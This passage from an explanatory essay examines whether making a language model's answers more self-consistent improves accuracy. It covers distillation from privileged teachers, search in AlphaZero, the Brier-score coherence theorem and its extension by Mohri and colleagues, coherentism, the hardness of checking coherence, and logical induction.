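where pₜ is the student's probabilities for the next piece of text at position t, qₜ is the teacher's, and D measures how far apart they are. A reward for the right answer would give one number for a whole response. The teacher gives a comparison at every position, so a 500-piece response yields 500 of them. Han and colleagues' OPCT works in much the same way, with a teacher that sees a prompt without the misleading hint.

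The extra information serves the same purpose as the rules. If it is a correct solution, the method relies on right answers, as a reward would. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) also uses an outcome reward, minus a penalty for diverging from the teacher. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) turns the extra information into a hint and caps how much any one candidate word can add to the loss. A developer without correct solutions could instead give the teacher the model's most common answer, but the student would then be learning from a vote among the model's own answers.

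A teacher that already has the solution doesn't need to try alternatives or check its work, so a student that copies it may learn to state confidently steps it couldn't have found. It's also unclear whether the benefit comes from the solution itself or from a longer prompt changing how the teacher writes, a question that *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) examines.

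### When search gives a better target than the model

Looking ahead helps if the model judges later positions better than earlier ones. This is usually true in chess, because a position one move from checkmate is easier to judge than one ten moves earlier. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the search in expert iteration as improving play several steps at a time instead of one. A language model benefits similarly if the smaller questions are easier than the original, or if checking a step is easier than thinking of it. The student must then be able to reproduce the result without the search, which Llama-2 could not do for maths.

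How a search combines its evaluations also matters. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of the positions it reaches, and Silver and colleagues argue that this cancels out many of the network's errors. Stockfish instead assumes that each player picks the move with the best evaluation, which favours moves whose evaluations are too high. If 20 moves are equally good and the program's evaluations of them have independent errors of typically 0.2, the move that looks best will on average appear 0.37 better than it is. Stockfish still plays superbly, so a deep enough search can evidently compensate for this bias.

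Like averaging over many writers, AlphaZero's averaging removes only the errors that differ from one evaluation to the next. Suppose the network in the three-move example overrated every position after A, at 0.5 instead of −0.2. The search would send most of its simulations to A, and training would then raise the probability the network gives A. The network and the search would agree more closely than before, but both would be wrong. In AlphaZero, the mistake should eventually show up in the results, because games that begin with A would keep ending badly. This isn't guaranteed, though, because the opponent is the same network and may not find the replies that exploit A. Silver and colleagues add random noise to the move probabilities so the program tries moves it would otherwise ignore, and Anthony and colleagues credit their search with considering several replies to each move.

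A language model that checks its own reasoning has no final result to check it against. If the model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the mistake will pass both of Yu and colleagues' filters, because neither drawing more samples nor reordering the options will change the answer. After distillation, the model would give the wrong answer immediately, without the written steps in which a reader might have noticed the mistake.

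## When more agreement brings more accuracy

Outcomes don't correct a model that only checks its own answers, so a developer would like to know when removing a contradiction is certain to make the answers more accurate. For example, mathematicians have proved that moving a forecaster's incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones lowers their total Brier score, a measure of error, whatever happens.

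### A guaranteed improvement

In the earlier example of rain and dry weather, moving the probabilities from 60/60 to 50/50 lowers the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50 whether or not it rains. The repair moves each probability by 0.1, so the squared distance moved is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which equals the reduction in error.

De Finetti proved this for the Brier score, as *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) recounts. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves it for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score only when they state the probability they really believe. The Brier score is proper, but absolute error is not, because someone who believes 60% expects an error of 0.48 from saying so and 0.47 from claiming 65%. The guarantee also fails for absolute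 error, since giving 60% to both a claim and its negation has a total error of exactly 1, the same as giving 50% to each.

The improvement can be larger than the squared distance. Predd and colleagues consider a forecast that gives 95% to one event and 55% to another that must happen whenever the first does. Suppose the first event is a team winning a tournament and the second is that team reaching the final. The nearest coherent forecast gives 75% to both, at a squared distance of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

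| What happens | Total score of 95% and 55% | Total score of 75% and 75% | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team wins the tournament | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| It loses the final | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| It doesn't reach the final | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The proof is geometric. A forecast for n events is a point with n coordinates. Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every one that doesn't. If the events are rain and dry weather, the outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A forecast is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the outcome points, so here the coherent forecasts form the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The forecast (0.6, 0.6) lies off the segment, and the nearest coherent forecast is (0.5, 0.5).

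Let f be the original forecast, g the nearest coherent one and v the point for what actually happens. The total Brier score of f is the squared distance from f to v. Because the set of coherent forecasts is convex (it has no dents or holes), the angle at g between f and v is at least a right angle, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖v − f‖² ≥ ‖v − g‖² + ‖g − f‖².

The repaired forecast therefore beats the original by at least the squared distance between them. This holds for every possible v, so nobody needs to know which one is true.

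The developer does need to know which outcomes are possible. Suppose a developer treats "the government wins tomorrow's vote" and "the government loses tomorrow's vote" as opposites, but parliament might postpone the vote. A model that gives each of them a 30% probability, and postponement 40%, is coherent. The developer's repair would raise both 30% figures to 50%. If parliament does postpone, the total score gets worse, from 0.18 to 0.50. If the model's probabilities are right, the score also gets worse on average, from 0.42 to 0.50. A faulty consistency check can therefore make forecasts less accurate as well as raise false alarms.

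### How narrow the guarantee is

The guarantee covers only the nearest coherent forecast and coherent forecasts very close to it. A coherent replacement for the 60/60 forecast is sure to score better only if it gives rain a probability between about 49% and 51%. A model that moved to 99% for rain and 1% for dry weather would be just as coherent, but its total score would be nearly 0 if it rained and 1.96 if it didn't. Training against a consistency penalty could lead to either the nearest coherent forecast or the 99/1 forecast unless something keeps the model near its original answers.

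The guarantee also covers only the total over all the related questions. ArbitrageForecaster kept a single answer from each set, so the guarantee didn't ensure that its forecasts would be better.

A better score doesn't always mean more right answers, either. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and dry weather 70%, and the repair changes these to 45% and 55%. If it rains, the total score improves from 0.65 to 0.605. But if we read any figure above 50% as "yes", the original model got one of the two questions right and the repaired model gets neither. Many experiments on self-training count right answers, so the theorem doesn't predict their results.

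Philosophers use the theorem to argue that people should have coherent beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, James Joyce gave the original argument in 1998. He listed conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet, and proved that under any such measure, every incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible state of the world. This gives a reason to be coherent that doesn't involve bets or money. But the proof compares incoherent beliefs only with particular coherent alternatives, so it doesn't show that coherent people or models are generally more accurate than incoherent ones.

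### From forecasts to whole models

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) apply the same geometry to language models in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*. They call a model coherent if it gives the same probabilities over answers to equivalent prompts, such as a question and its paraphrase. They look for the coherent model π̂ closest to an incoherent model π₀, averaging the distance over the prompts the model is likely to receive.

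They measure closeness with a Bregman divergence. For a convex (bowl-shaped) function F,

B(p ‖ q) = F(p) − F(q) − ∇F(q) · (p − q),

which is the gap between the value of F at p and the value predicted by extending a straight line from q. If F is the sum of squares, B is the ordinary squared distance. If F is the sum of p log p, B is the relative entropy, and reducing it lowers the model's log loss, the usual loss for language models. Different scoring rules correspond to different choices of F, so one proof covers them all.

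Their main result is that, averaged over prompts,

B(π\* ‖ π̂) ≤ B(π\* ‖ π₀) − B(π̂ ‖ π₀),

where π\* is the ideal model. The repaired model is closer to the ideal than the original was, by at least the distance the repair moved it.

This requires strong assumptions. The ideal model must answer the supposedly equivalent prompts identically, which restates the premise about the postponed vote. It must also belong to the set of models the developer searches, and that set must be convex, meaning that averaging the answers of any two models in the set gives another model in the set. The set of neural networks of a fixed size probably isn't exactly convex, and ordinary training doesn't find the exact nearest model.

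The constraints must also be convex, meaning that the average of any two coherent sets of probabilities is also coherent. The Cond check requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both. The figures 0%, 100% and 0% pass, as do 100%, 0% and 0%. Their average is 50%, 50% and 0%, which fails because half of 50% is 25%, not 0%. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Cond, which had the strongest link to accuracy on Paleka and colleagues' market questions.

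Mohri and colleagues relax some other assumptions. If the ideal model is not quite coherent, the repair still helps under squared distance as long as the ideal model is less than half as far from coherence as the original. The repair can also help if it only reduces incoherence to a small allowed level, which is closer to what a training penalty does. If the developer computes the repair from a sample of prompts, the guarantee weakens further, because the model that stays closest to π₀ on the sample may be farther from π\*.

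They also prove a converse, that any method with a guarantee of this form must amount to moving the model to the nearest model in a set that treats certain prompts alike. They present this as evidence that coherence is necessary for provable self-improvement, but the result is weaker than that, because the prompts are whichever ones the finished model happens to answer alike, and these needn't be equivalent in meaning. All their results are theoretical, so how much a real model would gain is an open question.

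### Choosing between repairs

"Nearest" depends on how the developer measures distance. Mohri and colleagues give an example in which a model gives probabilities of 10% and 80% for two inputs that should get the same answer. Three choices of F repair this by replacing both figures with their arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean. The last two columns show the total squared distance from the correct probability when that probability is 15% and when it is 75%.

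| Repair | New answer to both | If 15% is correct | If 75% is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% and 80% | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Arithmetic mean | 45% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Geometric mean | 28% | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Harmonic mean | 18% | 0.002 | 0.65 |

Each repair is certain to improve the answers by its own measure of distance, but not by the others. If 75% is correct, the geometric and harmonic means make the answers worse by squared distance. Mohri and colleagues looked for a repair that improves a model under every measure in a family, and found that one exists only under restrictive conditions. Even a compromise that minimises the largest of the distances can leave a model further from the ideal by one of the measures.

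The arithmetic mean is safe under squared distance, but it may still be a poor choice if one answer is more reliable than the other. Suppose a model's errors are typically 5 percentage points on one wording and 20 on another, and are independent. The average of the two answers is typically off by about 10 points, which is better than the second answer but twice as bad as the first. A developer who knew these error sizes would give the first answer 16 times as much weight as the second.

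The developer can't work out those sizes from the model's contradictions. The gap between the two answers is typically about 21 points, and it would be the same if the first wording were the unreliable one. With three wordings, the developer could use the three gaps to work out how reliable each wording is, but only if the wordings' errors are independent. If two wordings share a mistake, they agree more often, and the calculation wrongly treats them as the reliable pair. To rule that out, the developer needs some correct answers or another reason to trust one wording.

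### Coherent and wrong

The theorem doesn't help improve a forecast that is already coherent, because no other forecast beats it in every possible state. But a coherent forecast can still be very inaccurate. If a model gives 99% to a false claim and 1% to its negation, its total score is 1.96, while the contradictory 60/60 forecast never scores worse than 0.52. Thousands of beliefs can be coherent and wrong in the same way, as long as the model also accepts everything that follows from each mistake.

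Some philosophers hold a view called coherentism, which says that a belief is justified by fitting in with a person's other beliefs. Critics object that a well-plotted novel is coherent too, and that two coherent novels can contradict each other. We can't decide from coherence alone which of them to believe, or whether to believe either.

Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that a person's beliefs, unlike a novel, have to keep absorbing new observations that the person doesn't choose. If the beliefs stay coherent for years as this happens, the best explanation is that they are roughly true. This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on the observations. A language model absorbs an enormous number of human reports during pretraining, which is why Qiu and colleagues expect the most probable joint set of answers to be mostly true. When the model then trains only on its own outputs, it receives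 no new observations, so BonJour's reason for trusting its growing coherence no longer applies.

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave another defence of coherence in 1946, using the example of witnesses who independently tell the same story. Even if each witness is unreliable, their agreement is hard to explain unless the story is true. Suppose two witnesses each pick one of ten suspects. Each is right 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent people at random. They both pick the culprit 9% of the time and the same innocent person about 5.4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 62% of the time.

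If the second witness repeats what the first said, they always agree but are still right only 30% of the time. If both are guessing, each is right 10% of the time, and they are right no more often when they agree. Agreement raises accuracy here only if the witnesses are at least partly independent and each does better than chance.

Two answers from the same model come from the same weights and training text, so they are likely to share any mistake that was common in the text. Rewording a question or approaching it by a different route can make the answers more independent. But training the model to make its answers agree reduces their independence, so their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right.

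### Coherence through empty answers

A model can also become coherent by saying less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes an argument about people who believe or disbelieve claims instead of giving them probabilities. If a false belief is worse than a true one is good, believing two contradictory claims has a negative total value whichever is true, so suspending judgment on both is guaranteed to be better. This is a sensible reason to drop a contradiction, but it leaves the person with no opinion on either claim.

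The 60/60 forecast likewise becomes uninformative when it is corrected to 50/50, since someone who knew nothing about the weather might give the same figures. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast doesn't always do this. If a model gives rain a 95% chance and dry weather 15%, the nearest coherent forecast is 90% and 10%, which still strongly favors rain.

A penalty that depends only on the size of the contradiction doesn't distinguish between these repairs, because 90/10 and 50/50 both reduce the penalty to zero. But the 50/50 repair can make the model much less accurate. If events that a model gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time, its average Brier score on them is 0.09. Answering 50% every time raises that to 0.25. Majority-vote training can similarly produce a model that gives almost every question the same answer.

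Keeping the trained model close to the original prevents most of this, and Mohri and colleagues include closeness in their objective to preserve the original model's knowledge. But closeness also preserves confident mistakes that fit the model's other answers.

### Why nobody can check every belief at once

So far, the sets of related questions have been small. Larger sets are much harder to check. A forecast is coherent only if it is a weighted average of the possible combinations of outcomes, and n yes-or-no events can have as many as 2ⁿ combinations. That is about a billion for 30 events, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Andrews's linear program runs in polynomial time in the number of events and combinations, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of events.

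A better program is unlikely to avoid this problem in general. Suppose a model is certain of several hundred statements about a school timetable, such as that a teacher is never in two rooms at once and that two classes never overlap. These beliefs are coherent only if some timetable satisfies all of them, so checking their coherence means finding out whether one exists. A finished timetable is quick to check, but computer scientists know of no method that can always find one in a reasonable time, and most doubt that such a method exists. Checking the coherence of probabilities in general is at least as hard, because certainty is a special case of probability.

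Developers therefore check small groups of questions, but a model can pass every one of these checks and still be incoherent. Suppose a model is certain that exactly one of A and B is true, exactly one of B and C, and exactly one of A and C. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't.

Mathematical claims are harder still. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If this claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent reasoner can never give a statement a lower probability than something that implies it, so it must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the reasoner must give it a probability of 0%.

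A sensible answer from someone who hasn't done the calculation is about 10%, which is incoherent either way. Moving to the nearest coherent answer would improve the score, as the theorem guarantees, but that answer is the truth, so the developer would have to calculate the digit to find it. Pushing a model to be certain before it has done that calculation would usually make it less accurate.

### Settling for coherence in the limit

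Garrabrant and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a weaker standard that a program can meet. They imagine a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily, while a slow process proves theorems one by one. A statement's probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices, using any strategy a program can compute in polynomial time.

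The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader, risking only a finite amount, can make unlimited profits over time. The reasoner can make mistakes, but not in a pattern that an efficient trader could exploit forever. A Dutch book argument is stricter, because it would forbid every guaranteed loss, including one that a trader could find only by first calculating the digits of π.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can satisfy the criterion, and that many desirable properties follow from it. One is coherence in the limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that every provable statement eventually gets a probability of 1, every disprovable one gets 0, and if one statement provably implies another, the first ends up no more probable than the second.

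Coherence in the limit alone is a very weak requirement. If a program will output a single number, a reasoner could give 100% to both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" until the program finished, and still be coherent in the end. Logical inductors do better because traders would profit from such a pattern. The inductors learn that the two claims exclude each other, often long before they can work out either. If late digits of π are hard to predict, they also learn to give about 10% to a distant digit being a 7. They are more accurate than someone who pretends to be certain, although their beliefs may still be incoherent at any given time.

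Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because the program uses its resources inefficiently and they have only poor bounds on how long the good behaviour takes to appear. The program also relies on theorems to settle the bets, much as the rules of chess settle AlphaZero's games, so traders who understand mathematics outperform those who don't. A model that checks only its own answers doesn't have this signal.

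Garrabrant and colleagues also distinguish between uncertainty that more thinking can resolve, such as whether a distant digit of π is odd, and uncertainty that only observation can resolve, such as how a hidden coin landed. Making a model's beliefs fit together can bring out what follows from information it already has, such as the consequences of a rule or the answer to a sum it has yet to compute, but it can't reveal how the coin landed.
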